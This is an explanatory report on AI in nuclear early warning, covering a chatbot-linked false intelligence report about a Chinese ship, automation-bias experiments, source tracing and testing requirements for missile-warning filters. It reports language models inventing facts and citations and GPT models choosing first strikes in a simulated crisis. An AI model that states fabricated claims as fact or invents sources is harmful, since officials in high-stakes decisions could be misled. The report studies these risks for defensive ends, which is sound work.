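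Officials neither confirmed nor denied the account. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official later declined to comment on specific intelligence reports but said the department was committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs", according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

The type of mistake is also unclear. The chatbot may have invented a fact, misread an entry in the manifest, or treated an item with ordinary industrial uses as nuclear equipment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), a news agency report, attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst, while other accounts attribute it to the chatbot. This affects the remedy, because a better model would not help if the analyst had misunderstood a correct answer.

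CNN's sources thought the problem went beyond one analyst, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. They described fabricated AI output elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, pressure to produce reports faster, and younger analysts who trusted the tools too readily. That trust resembles automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Different parts of the government used different tools, and officials said there was no single standard for checking their output.

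Officials had time to re-examine the report about the ship because it was not a missile warning, and arranging a boarding takes far longer than a launch decision allows. If a false report reached a warning centre during a missile alert, officials would have only minutes to check it.

### How language models can add to the noise

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict likely next words. It can produce a fluent statement about a ship even without good evidence. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common tests make this problem worse. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model scores best by always guessing. An intelligence analyst should work under almost the opposite rule, because a confident false claim can do far more harm than missing information.

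A summary can overstate a report without inventing anything. An informant's "may be carrying dual-use valves" can become "is carrying nuclear components" after two or three rounds of shortening. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to make broader claims than the original research supported. Asking the models for accuracy did not solve the problem. Newer models may overgeneralize less, and scientific papers differ from intelligence reports, but losing a "may" or a "some" would matter at least as much in a warning.

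The more offices that summarize a report in turn, the more likely it is to lose an important qualification. If each summary has a 20% chance of dropping the qualification, there is a 49% chance that it will be gone after three summaries.

People also drop qualifications when they repeat a report, as coverage of the Chinese ship shows. Hindustan Times and Outlook India attribute the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to two of the four sources, while Ynetnews attributes them to all four. Someone who read only Ynetnews would think those details had twice as much support.

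A language model can also make one source look like several. It might search a database, find five reports that all repeat one informant, and write that "multiple reports confirm" the claim. This is circular reporting, in which copies of a claim return as apparent confirmation of it. The effect on a probability can be enormous. Suppose each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, which is weak evidence, and the chance of the event beforehand was 1 in 1,000:

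| Number of reports | Probability if the reports are independent | Probability if all of them copy one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.3% |

If a program counted ten copies of a weak report as separate evidence, it would rate a remote possibility as nearly certain. AI makes copies easier to produce and harder to recognise, because it can reword a claim completely each time. AI output can also enter the database. If nobody had caught the false report about the ship, another analyst's chatbot might later have found it and cited it as official intelligence.

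Asking a second model to check the first is only a partial safeguard, because both may read the same false report.

### Earlier warning or more convincing errors

Some specialists think AI could still improve strategic warning, which means warning of a crisis or war days or months ahead. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint study by a US policy organisation and the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, describes two uses as especially promising. AI could follow more indicators of conflict than people can, and it could quickly set out the possible consequences of a sudden shock. The second use might help most with countries that intelligence agencies seldom watch closely.

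Part of the study's case is that analysts are short of time, may not know that a useful source exists, and can become attached to a theory. A program that monitored troop movements day and night might also detect a change sooner. The study mentions a company's reportedly accurate predictions of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a US military program, Raven Sentry, that predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan.

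Neither example supports much confidence about nuclear war. Taliban attacks were common enough to give developers plenty of cases to learn from. One correctly predicted invasion means little without a count of the same program's false alarms. Balakrishnan and colleagues say that no AI system can yet predict geopolitical flashpoints reliably. The obstacles they name are scarce, inconsistent data and the difficulty of modelling individual leaders, who may act on impulse.

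In *Foreign Affairs* in December 2025, the nuclear security specialist Erin Dumbacher warned that deepfakes, convincing fake recordings or images made with AI, could lead officials to believe an attack was coming. She also warned that AI systems could find signs of an attack in meaningless patterns.

The same shortage of data creates a risk of false patterns. Suppose a program checks 10,000 possible indicators against a handful of past wars, and each useless indicator has a 1% chance of appearing to fit. About 100 will fit by accident. Each would look like a discovery, and there are too few wars to retest them all.

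Deepfakes have already appeared in wartime. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. In June 2023 several Russian stations broadcast a fake address in which Vladimir Putin declared martial law in border regions. Officials exposed both quickly, and neither caused a military disaster. A better fake could take longer to expose, but even a perfect one would not make radar falsely detect a missile.

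A fake is more dangerous when it coincides with a sensor error. Under the rule Blair described, a convincing video of a leader ordering an attack could supply one of the two positive signs needed for a high-confidence warning, and a false satellite track could supply the other. Deepfakes could also cause a miss if officials rejected a genuine recording because they expected a fake.

Much of the disagreement is about time. A program that draws attention to unusual troop movements three weeks before a possible war gives analysts a reason to collect more evidence, and a false alarm may waste a few days of their work. Dumbacher's concern applies much more strongly during the last half hour. Balakrishnan and colleagues also want analysts to treat a model's output as one data point to compare with others, rather than as finished intelligence. According to CNN, the analyst in the Chinese ship case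 turned the model's output straight into a finished report.

### Tracing sources and finding copies

Source tracing records where each claim came from and what happened to it. A claim about a cargo might begin with an intercepted message, pass through a translation, a summary and a chatbot, and end in a report to a commander. If every step keeps a link to the one before, software can trace reports back to their origins and count five reports with the same origin as one piece of evidence. The record can also show that a machine wrote part of a report, which commanders did not know at first about the report on the ship.

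Duplicate detection looks for copies when those links are missing. Exact copies are easy to find. To find near copies, a program can divide each report into overlapping groups of words and count the groups that both reports share. If one report has 200 groups, another has 180, and they share 150, there are 230 distinct groups in total, so their similarity is 150/230, or 65%. A language model could bring this figure close to zero by rewriting every sentence, so newer programs compare meanings instead.

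Comparing reports by meaning creates a new danger that the program will discard real confirmation. Two independent witnesses to the same event should give similar accounts, and the program could delete one as a duplicate. It is safer to group similar reports and keep all of them, so that an analyst can decide whether they share a source.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct details. Suppose two sources each get a detail wrong 10% of the time, and there are ten equally likely ways to be wrong. If they work independently, they will make the same mistake 0.1% of the time. If one copies the other 80% of the time, they will share a mistake about 8% of the time. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 80, while a shared correct detail hardly changes them.

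Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava applied this idea to online bookshops in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009). Their program estimated which shops were copying from others and gave copied information less weight. It identified books' authors correctly more often than a simple majority vote did. This is evidence that the method can work on ordinary copying, but it doesn't show that the method can withstand deliberate deception by a hostile intelligence service.

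The strongest evidence for source tracing in intelligence is the failure to do it before the US invasion of Iraq in 2003. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had supplied about a hundred reports and whose account turned out to be false. US intelligence also cited another informant in support, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled him a fabricator. No one had linked the agency's warning to his earlier reports, so analysts kept using them.

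Public information can create the same false agreement. Ferguson, writing for Marine Corps University, argues that public information has been used to build false consensus at times of political instability, and that US forces now rely on it more. In a harmless example, counting the outlets that covered the Chinese ship would greatly exaggerate the support for the story. At least five carried it within days, but their accounts of the incident all came from CNN, whose four sources may have learned about it from the same internal inquiry.

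Tracing would have exposed a weakness in these cases, but there appears to be no public trial of whether it makes warnings more accurate. Tracing also helps only if people act on what it reveals. Some US officials doubted Curveball before the war, but the claim still reached the United Nations.

A list of citations is not enough either. Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four AI search tools in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) and found that about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentences they accompanied. Current tools may do much better, but someone should still compare important claims with the original text. The system should also record its sources as it retrieves them, because a model asked afterwards where a claim came from may invent a plausible answer.

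Secrecy makes tracing harder. Agencies hide their informants' names, sometimes from one another, so an analyst may not be able to tell that two agencies are paying the same person. A shared code for each informant could show the overlap without revealing the name. It would also let an agency that discovered a fabricator mark every report that depended on him, including summaries other offices had already written.

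## Experiments on how people respond to machine warnings

The US promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions offers less protection if automation bias leads that person to trust a filter over other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias can leave users unable to meaningfully control an AI system. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine when it is right. Psychologists have studied both errors for decades, mostly with volunteers doing simple tasks, and very few experiments resemble nuclear warning.

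### A simulated crisis with North Korea

The closest experiment is in Tao Burga's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, in which 113 people judged five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Burga wrote the thesis at Brown University, according to *Tao Burga*, a profile by IAPS, a policy institute he later joined.

Participants had one minute and 45 seconds for each crisis. They read 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications, then estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

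Two of the three groups also received risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Burga controlled the contents. For one group, the assessments roughly matched the outcomes of the first four crises. The other group was once shown a very high risk in a crisis that was plainly calm. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but both groups saw a 67% chance of attack and a recommendation to strike first.

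| What participants had | Struck first in the fifth crisis | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that had been right four times | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| An AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The percentages and the total of 113 people imply that only eight more people struck first with the reliable AI than with no AI. With groups this small, the true rate with a reliable AI could be from slightly above the rate without AI to about 12 times that rate. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that a reliable AI makes first strikes more likely, but it is too small to show by how much with any precision.

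Following the AI could have been reasonable. It supposedly used the same 25 indicators as the participants, so it had no extra information about North Korea, but it might have weighed the indicators better. Its four correct assessments were weak evidence of that, because a program that was wrong half the time would still get four in a row right about once in 16 attempts.

Participants tended to strike once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%. By the threshold formula, that cutoff makes sense only if a mistaken first strike is about 1.6 times as harmful as failing to strike. Few people would defend that ratio for a nuclear war, so many participants may have treated the decision as a guess about what North Korea would do.

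About 68% of participants said they had no relevant expertise, and only 9% had a military connection. The experiment tested the effect in a single crisis, and the AI always combined its estimate with advice to strike, so it is unclear which of the two persuaded people. A missile-warning filter would give no such advice. No group received the same assessment from a human expert. Burga acknowledges that people might have followed a credible human just as readily, in which case the bias would not be specific to machines.

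He also gave the crises to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two language models that are now old. In the fifth crisis, neither model struck without an AI assessment. With a reliable assessment, GPT-3.5 struck in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. Newer models may behave quite differently.

### Telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones

A much larger experiment did compare machine advice with human advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested, and chose at random whether the advice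 was right.

Participants changed 23% of their answers. They followed the human adviser more often than the AI when both were well tested, but followed the AI more often when both were still undergoing testing. This makes it harder to attribute Burga's result to a special trust in machines.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to accept its advice. They changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that further knowledge corrects this. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

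In May 2025 researchers repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. It focused on the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. In those rounds, including trials in which the AI was right, the cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the public. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for other differences between the groups.

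The cadets also responded more sensibly to the description of the adviser. They changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, and it hardly mattered whether the adviser was human.

Military training may explain these results, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and so had good reason to take advice. The difference in how the two groups responded to advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. But the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets three years later, when chatbots were far more familiar.

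The rate of about 45% at which both groups appear to have rejected correct AI advice is probably too high. If it were accurate, distrust would be a much bigger problem than automation bias. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, if 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of them, there would be 519 such trials, almost exactly the 516 in the published results. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

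Real crews have both relied too much on machines and wrongly rejected their output. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which errors by the US Patriot air-defence system, and crews' habit of leaving it on automatic settings, contributed to three deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

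### Lost trust and slower responses

Laboratory experiments support Richard Betts's argument that false alarms make people doubt later warnings. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton kept volunteers busy with one task while alarms sounded for another. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About nine in ten volunteers roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. This is a poor strategy if people cannot tell which alarms are real, because someone who responds to a random quarter of them will ignore three quarters of the real events.

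False alarms also slow people down. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995), Getty, Swets and colleagues gave volunteers a tracking task and occasional warnings to respond to. The smaller the share of warnings that were real, the longer the volunteers took to respond.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had volunteers watch gauges with an automated aid while doing another task. An aid that often raised false alarms harmed overall performance more than one that often missed events. People responded less to its alarms and also trusted it less when it was silent. Neither error was a disaster in this task, so the result doesn't show that missile-warning designers should prefer misses.

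Trained people who can see the situation for themselves may be less affected by false alarms. In a 2009 study, Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions, nearly half of which were false. The researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more of the true ones or responded more slowly. Controllers could see the traffic themselves and had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

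Missile-warning crews also have procedures that require them to check alarms. US bomber crews started their engines on 3 June 1980 and again three days later, so one false alarm had not taught them to ignore the next. Strict procedures matter because even a good filter would leave the proportion of real events far lower than in any of these experiments. The Space Force's filter would raise the share of satellite tracks that are real from about 0.08% to 0.4%. If crews responded as the volunteers did, they would ignore almost everything with or without the filter.

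### Alarms that show how likely an event is

A graded alarm gives the likelihood of an event instead of a yes or no. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988), using colours for one version and spoken phrases for another. Volunteers performed a tracking task while deciding whether a set of numbers contained a signal. The graded alarms helped them divide their attention and did not necessarily add to their mental workload.

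In 2014, Wiczorek and Manzey compared graded alarms with yes-or-no alarms. Volunteers with graded alarms trusted the system more, responded to its alarms more often and did better at both tasks. When volunteers could also check the raw data, they made better decisions with either kind of alarm, but checking made them worse at their other task only with the yes-or-no alarm.

The weaker of the two hypothetical programs in the discussion of detection theory shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose it receives 1,000 missile tracks and a million harmless ones. A yes-or-no alarm has to use a low threshold to detect 99% of the missiles. A graded alarm can keep that threshold for "possible" and use a higher one for "likely":

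| Alarm | Missiles reported | Harmless tracks reported | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 990 | 47,000 | 2% |
| Graded: "likely" | 900 | 3,300 | 21% |
| Graded: "possible" | 90 | 43,700 | 0.2% |

Operators can deal with 4,200 "likely" tracks first and find most of the missiles among them. The program now gives them information that the yes-or-no alarm left out, though it is no better than before at telling missiles from harmless objects.

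As with Northrop's plan to mark doubtful tracks, operators might stop looking at the lower category, shown in the bottom row. Here they would miss 90 missiles, and the graded alarm would become a yes-or-no alarm with a much higher threshold than its designers intended.

### Why a nearly perfect filter is hard to check

Kahn and colleagues' aircraft tests and Burga's crises all involved a machine giving bad advice. A filter's most dangerous mistake is to give no warning at all, and people respond differently to silence than to bad advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people respond to missing warnings in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simple flying task and watched gauges, some with the help of a computer that reported important events. When the computer failed to report an event that the gauges showed clearly, its users noticed it only about 59% of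 the time. Students without the computer noticed about 97% of the same events.

People also check a machine less when it performs consistently. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked volunteers to supervise an automatic engine monitor while doing other tasks. The volunteers caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed the same, and about four fifths when its reliability alternated between high and low. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also found more automation bias across several studies when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

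Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, point out that a missile warning system will nearly always be right when it reports "no attack", because attacks are so rare. Operators may then overestimate how well it detects attacks. A program that had reported "no attack" every minute since 1960 would have a perfect record, even if it was not connected to any sensor. Falcone and colleagues think the problem gets worse when operators can no longer see the raw data, but they support this with an argument and an invented story about a sergeant, not an experiment.

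The filter's mistakes would also be rare. If the Space Force's filter wrongly marked 0.4% of real tracks as doubtful, it would make this mistake roughly once every four years at the official rate of about five real events a month. In that time, it would correctly mark about 240,000 false tracks. Many operators would finish their posting without seeing a mistake.

Experiments on searching for rare objects suggest that people would be bad at finding that one track. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported in 2013 that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in test cases added to their ordinary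 breast-screening work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% in a session where half of the cases had cancer.

People in these searches keep their ability to recognise the object but mostly raise their threshold for reporting it. That suits a rare object, but not one as dangerous to miss as a missile.

Operators may also lose skill because they get less practice. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22% afterwards. Differences between the two groups of patients could explain some of the drop.

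Some skills seem to last better than others. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that most could still fly well by hand. They had more trouble with tasks that required thought, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A warning operator might remember how to send a report but lose the judgement to recognise an odd track. If a filter removed 80% of false tracks, operators would have only a fifth as many examples of clutter to learn from.

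Horowitz (2026) is more hopeful and thinks automation bias may decline as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. This fits his results with the public and the cadets. But people who use AI in general see it make many mistakes, while an officer who worked for years with one reliable filter would see almost none, and so could be sceptical of chatbots and still trust the filter too much.

### Training with planted failures

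Burga's experiment suggests that letting people see the AI fail once could be a simple remedy. Participants who had seen it fail were no more likely to strike than those without AI, but the groups were small, so a difference of up to about 13 percentage points could still exist. These participants might also have ignored a correct warning, which nobody tested. The AI was wrong in the fifth crisis, so anyone who ignored everything it reported would have done well.

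Operators may lose too much trust in a filter after seeing it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen a program make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. Burga's participants saw a failure in one crisis out of four, so it was reasonable for them to lose some trust, but a filter that fails once in several hundred real events deserves much more trust than theirs did.

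Other evidence suggests that planted failures can encourage checking rather than outright distrust. In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automatic aid. Those who experienced a few of the aid's failures during training later looked at more of the information needed to verify its advice, though they still didn't check everything. Kahn and colleagues also cite a recent review which found that the best designs encourage users to verify a machine's output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

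In 2007, Wolfe's group found that a related method helped volunteers search for rare objects. Short bursts of practice with many targets, and feedback on every answer, helped them keep a suitable threshold when targets became rare again. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage to test screeners and give them targets to find.

In missile warning, trainers could add one recorded missile track a week to the roughly 1,200 that the filter marks as doubtful. Operators would then encounter mistakes about 200 times as often as in the example above. This should keep them checking the doubtful tracks, but it could also make the filter seem much less reliable than it is, unless they learn afterwards which tracks were planted. Planting false alarms would not serve the same purpose, because it would teach operators to question warnings rather than to look for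 missiles the filter missed. Training on live equipment would also bring back the hazard that caused the false alarm of November 1979.

### From volunteers to crews and presidents

Experiments like these are good at showing cause and effect. Burga assigned people to groups at random, so apart from chance, the AI's record is the best explanation for the difference between the groups. The experiments are much less useful for predicting how often a trained crew would make the same mistake.

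Burga notes that automation bias could be weaker in a real crisis, because people take more care when the stakes are high and senior leaders may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. It could also be stronger, because officers would be under much greater stress, could not read every piece of data behind a warning, and might have years of good experience with the system instead of four correct assessments.

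Surveys of specialists can't settle which is more likely. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 practitioners, including 42 experts on nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 62% of those 42 put automation bias under time pressure among their top three risks for nuclear weapon systems, and the same share chose wrong or ambiguous recommendations from AI. Each figure reflects the worries of about 26 well-informed people, who had no more data on real nuclear crews than anyone else.

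Leaders may also judge the risks differently from the public. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025, *Out of the Loop*) gave British MPs and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear use. The public thought accidental use was more likely if Russia had automated its launch system, but automation made no significant difference to the MPs' estimates. The experiment concerned an opponent's launch system, not a warning filter, so it is weak evidence about automation bias, but it is a reason not to assume that politicians will share the public's caution about machines.

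More realistic tests are beginning to appear, such as the prototype simulation of nuclear crisis decisions in a European Leadership Network (2026) workshop on human and machine bias. A simulation with serving warning crews would be more informative, particularly if it lasted long enough for them to get used to a filter that was almost always right.

Crews also work in teams, which none of the experiments with AI advice tested. If three officers each had a 31% chance of following a false warning and judged it independently, all three would follow it only about 3% of the time. But they would be looking at the same output after seeing the same system give good results for years, so all three would probably follow it much more often than that.

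## What to require of a filter before and after it enters service

If every officer on duty sees the same output, most of the protection against a filter's mistakes has to come from its design, its testing and the rules for using it. The evidence supports ten requirements that a government could write into a contract or a military order. All of them have drawbacks, and there are serious objections to some.

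### Naming the error and who sets the threshold

An order for a filter should name the error that the filter must reduce. "Fewer false alarms" could mean fewer false tracks on an operator's screen, fewer conferences or fewer alerts to the president. A clearer order might require the contractor to halve the number of false satellite tracks that operators treat as urgent, while marking no more than one real launch in 1,000 as doubtful. The second limit prevents the contractor from meeting the first just by raising the threshold.

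The order should also name a commander to set the threshold and record how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If nobody has this job, the threshold will be whatever default an engineer chose. The nuclear-test treaty organisation, for example, counted a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one.

Writing the ratio down takes senior people's time and exposes them to blame. The ratio is a guess, but every threshold implies a ratio, whether or not anyone has written it down. An opponent who learned the threshold could design an attack to stay below it, but the commander can keep the number secret while the government publishes who is responsible.

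### Marking doubtful tracks and keeping the data behind them

A filter should move a doubtful track down the list but keep it in the system. It should delete only what software can identify with certainty, such as a duplicate message.

Marking doubtful tracks saves most of the work that deleting them would, and it preserves the evidence that several of them provide together. At the Space Force's published rates, a filter would mark about 5,200 tracks a month, or one every eight minutes. If they arrived independently, five would fall within the same clock minute only about once in ten years. Clusters would be more common in practice, because one bank of sunlit cloud can produce several false tracks. Software could bring a cluster to an officer's attention even if each track had a low score, but not if the filter had deleted the tracks.

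The main objection is that operators may learn to ignore marked tracks. The order should therefore state when a marked track returns to the top of the list, for example when a second sensor detects the same object. Operators should also be able to promote a track themselves. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) describes a related Russian arrangement for the opposite error. When the system sends leaders an automatic warning, the duty operator reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is an error.

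Operators can question the filter's mark only if they can see the measurements behind it. The system should keep a store of recent raw data and a direct feed from the sensors that bypasses the filter. Feeds like this showed that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false. This takes bandwidth, storage and trained people. Some satellites cannot transmit everything they record, so their operators could instead ask for a random sample of the data that the onboard software drops.

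A duty officer with other work to do probably can't study infrared images in the last minutes of a missile's flight, so a second operator should do it. Even if nobody could study the images in time, auditors would need the stored data later.

### Confidence scores and unfamiliar objects

The filter should show a calibrated confidence that an object is a missile or rocket. Testers can check this, but only roughly for low scores. If the filter gives each of 10,000 tracks a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a launch, about 10 should turn out to be launches, but any count from 4 to 17 would be consistent with good calibration. Nobody can run the same check on a confidence score for an attack, so the filter should not display one, even if it is the number commanders most want.

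A separate check should flag objects that differ from the training data, and the filter should never lower the priority of a flagged object. If the check flagged 1% of tracks, operators would have about two extra tracks a day to examine. An opponent could exploit this rule by launching many odd objects to overwhelm the operators, but the sudden increase would at least alert them that something was happening.

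### Keeping one assessment free of the shared model

At least one sensor chain should use no model, training data or processing software that the other chain uses, because a second sensor loses most of its value if it shares the first one's errors. *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) proposes a similar safeguard, with several algorithms trained on different data and independent sources for checking their conclusions. Different training data would help, but two programs could still rely on the same simulator or software library, so the contractor should list every component that the chains share.

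This requires separate teams, and one chain may perform worse than it could with the shared model. Hypersonic weapons are a harder problem because ground radars detect them late in flight. Hruby and Miller suggest that two different types of satellite sensor might confirm each other instead. There would still be two physical measurements, but the same ground software could process both unless the order forbade it.

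### One doubtful track in two designs

Suppose a ship launches a research rocket during a political crisis, an hour later than its launch notice stated. At first, cloud hides part of the plume.

| Time after first detection | Poor design | Good design |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | The filter scores the track 0.4, below its threshold of 0.5, and deletes it | The filter marks the track as doubtful and unfamiliar but leaves it on the screen |
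| 2 minutes | The rocket clears the cloud and a new track appears. Without the early detections, the software places the launch hundreds of kilometres from the ship | The software uses the whole path, places the launch near the ship and displays the notice, pointing out the difference in time |
| 3 minutes | A fused score that includes intelligence about the crisis gives a 92% chance of attack | The satellite assessment is "probably a rocket", with no figure for an attack. The duty officer calls a display conference |
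| 6 minutes | The radar program, trained on the same simulations, also classifies the object as an attacking missile | Separate radar software confirms a real object and predicts that it will fall in the sea area named in the notice |
| Result | The commander has a 92% warning that a second sensor seems to confirm | The commander has a real rocket, a late launch and no sign of an attack |

A developer could defend each choice in the poor design. Deletion saves work, a single score is easy to read, and one set of simulations is cheaper than two. The good design takes more work, because an operator must spend several minutes on a harmless rocket.

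If the object had been a missile from a submarine near the ship, the good design would have shown it from the first seconds, and its path would not have matched the notice. The poor design would have lost two minutes. In Marsh's model, that is most of the time a president has to decide if he or she waits for radar confirmation.

### How much testing a failure rate needs

By the 3/*n* rule, supporting a contract requirement of "no more than one miss in 1,000" takes a test of about 3,000 launches without a miss. If the filter misses one launch, the test has to be nearly 60% larger to support the same claim.

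| Miss rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Real launches needed with no misses | Real launches needed with one miss | Time to observe the no-miss number at 65 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 5 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 46 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 460 years |

If the satellites detect 360 missiles a month, as Hayes's figures imply, collecting the data for the middle row would take only about eight months. The first step is therefore to find out how many real launches the Space Force has on record.

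A test no larger than these minimums would also reject many good filters. A filter that misses one launch in 2,000 has half the miss rate allowed in the middle row, but only a 22% chance of completing a 3,000-launch test without a miss. Buyers should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many misses they will accept.

None of this can measure performance in a nuclear attack, because no recordings of one exist. A simulated attack with 1,000 missiles does not provide 1,000 independent tests, because an unusual flight path that hides one missile from the filter will probably hide the others that use it. Simulating a thousand different attacks would show only how well the filter handles attacks the simulator's designers imagined. Marion Messmer, writing for Chatham House, considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key obstacle to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

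Contractors should report a measured miss rate for ordinary launches and, separately, list the attack scenarios they tried and the failures they found. A single miss rate for an attack would mostly reflect how the simulator was built, though officials may dislike not having one.

### Trials before the filter enters service

In a silent trial, the filter processes live data beside the old system, but nobody on duty sees its output. Reviewers later compare the two systems' outputs and investigate every disagreement. The nuclear-test treaty organisation ran a similar 13-month comparison of two programs on the same detections.

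A year-long silent trial would include about 65 real launches, enough to show only that the miss rate is below about 5%, so recorded launches are better for measuring misses. The trial shows whether the software can cope with late, missing and duplicated data, and its thousands of false tracks give a good estimate of how many the filter would remove. It requires running two systems for a year. If the new filter is better, operators also have to put up with the old one's errors for that year.

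A silent trial cannot show how people will use the filter. A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, recommends testing AI with operators in realistic conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. Crews should use the filter under these conditions in a simulator, after the silent trial and before the filter goes live.

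Testers should also insert recorded and simulated launches into a copy of the sensor data, before the first processing step, and follow them through to a separate display. This tests the whole chain, including the connections between programs, which tests of each program would miss, but it risks repeating the error of November 1979. Labelling the test data is not enough, because an intruder might hide a real attack by labelling its data as a test. Physically separate equipment is safer but more expensive, and it cannot reveal a fault in the live connections. Operators can test those connections with messages that do not resemble an attack warning, as NORAD began doing after 1980.

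### Checks that continue in service

Auditors should regularly look for real launches among the tracks that the filter marked as doubtful. Random sampling is a weak way to do this. If auditors checked 3,000 marked tracks and found no launches, they could conclude only that fewer than 1 in 1,000 was real. At 5,200 marked tracks a month, the filter could still be losing five launches, as many real events as the Space Force says occur in a month.

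Auditors would work more efficiently if they started with launches known from radar, public announcements and later intelligence, only about 65 a year, and checked how the filter treated each one. This method misses launches that no other source recorded, so auditors should also examine marked tracks with scores just below the threshold. Hays recommends independent audits and names proprietary software and excessive secrecy as obstacles. Governments would have to negotiate access to the software before signing the contract, and would probably pay more for it.

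The filter also needs a new test after every change to its software, its threshold or the sensors that supply its data. Rerunning old recordings is quick, but if developers see which launches each version missed and correct for them, the recordings gradually become training data. An independent tester should therefore keep some recordings secret and tell the developers only the overall result. Retesting could delay an urgent security repair, so the commander should be able to install the repair immediately, provided that the previous version keeps running beside the repaired one until the testers finish.

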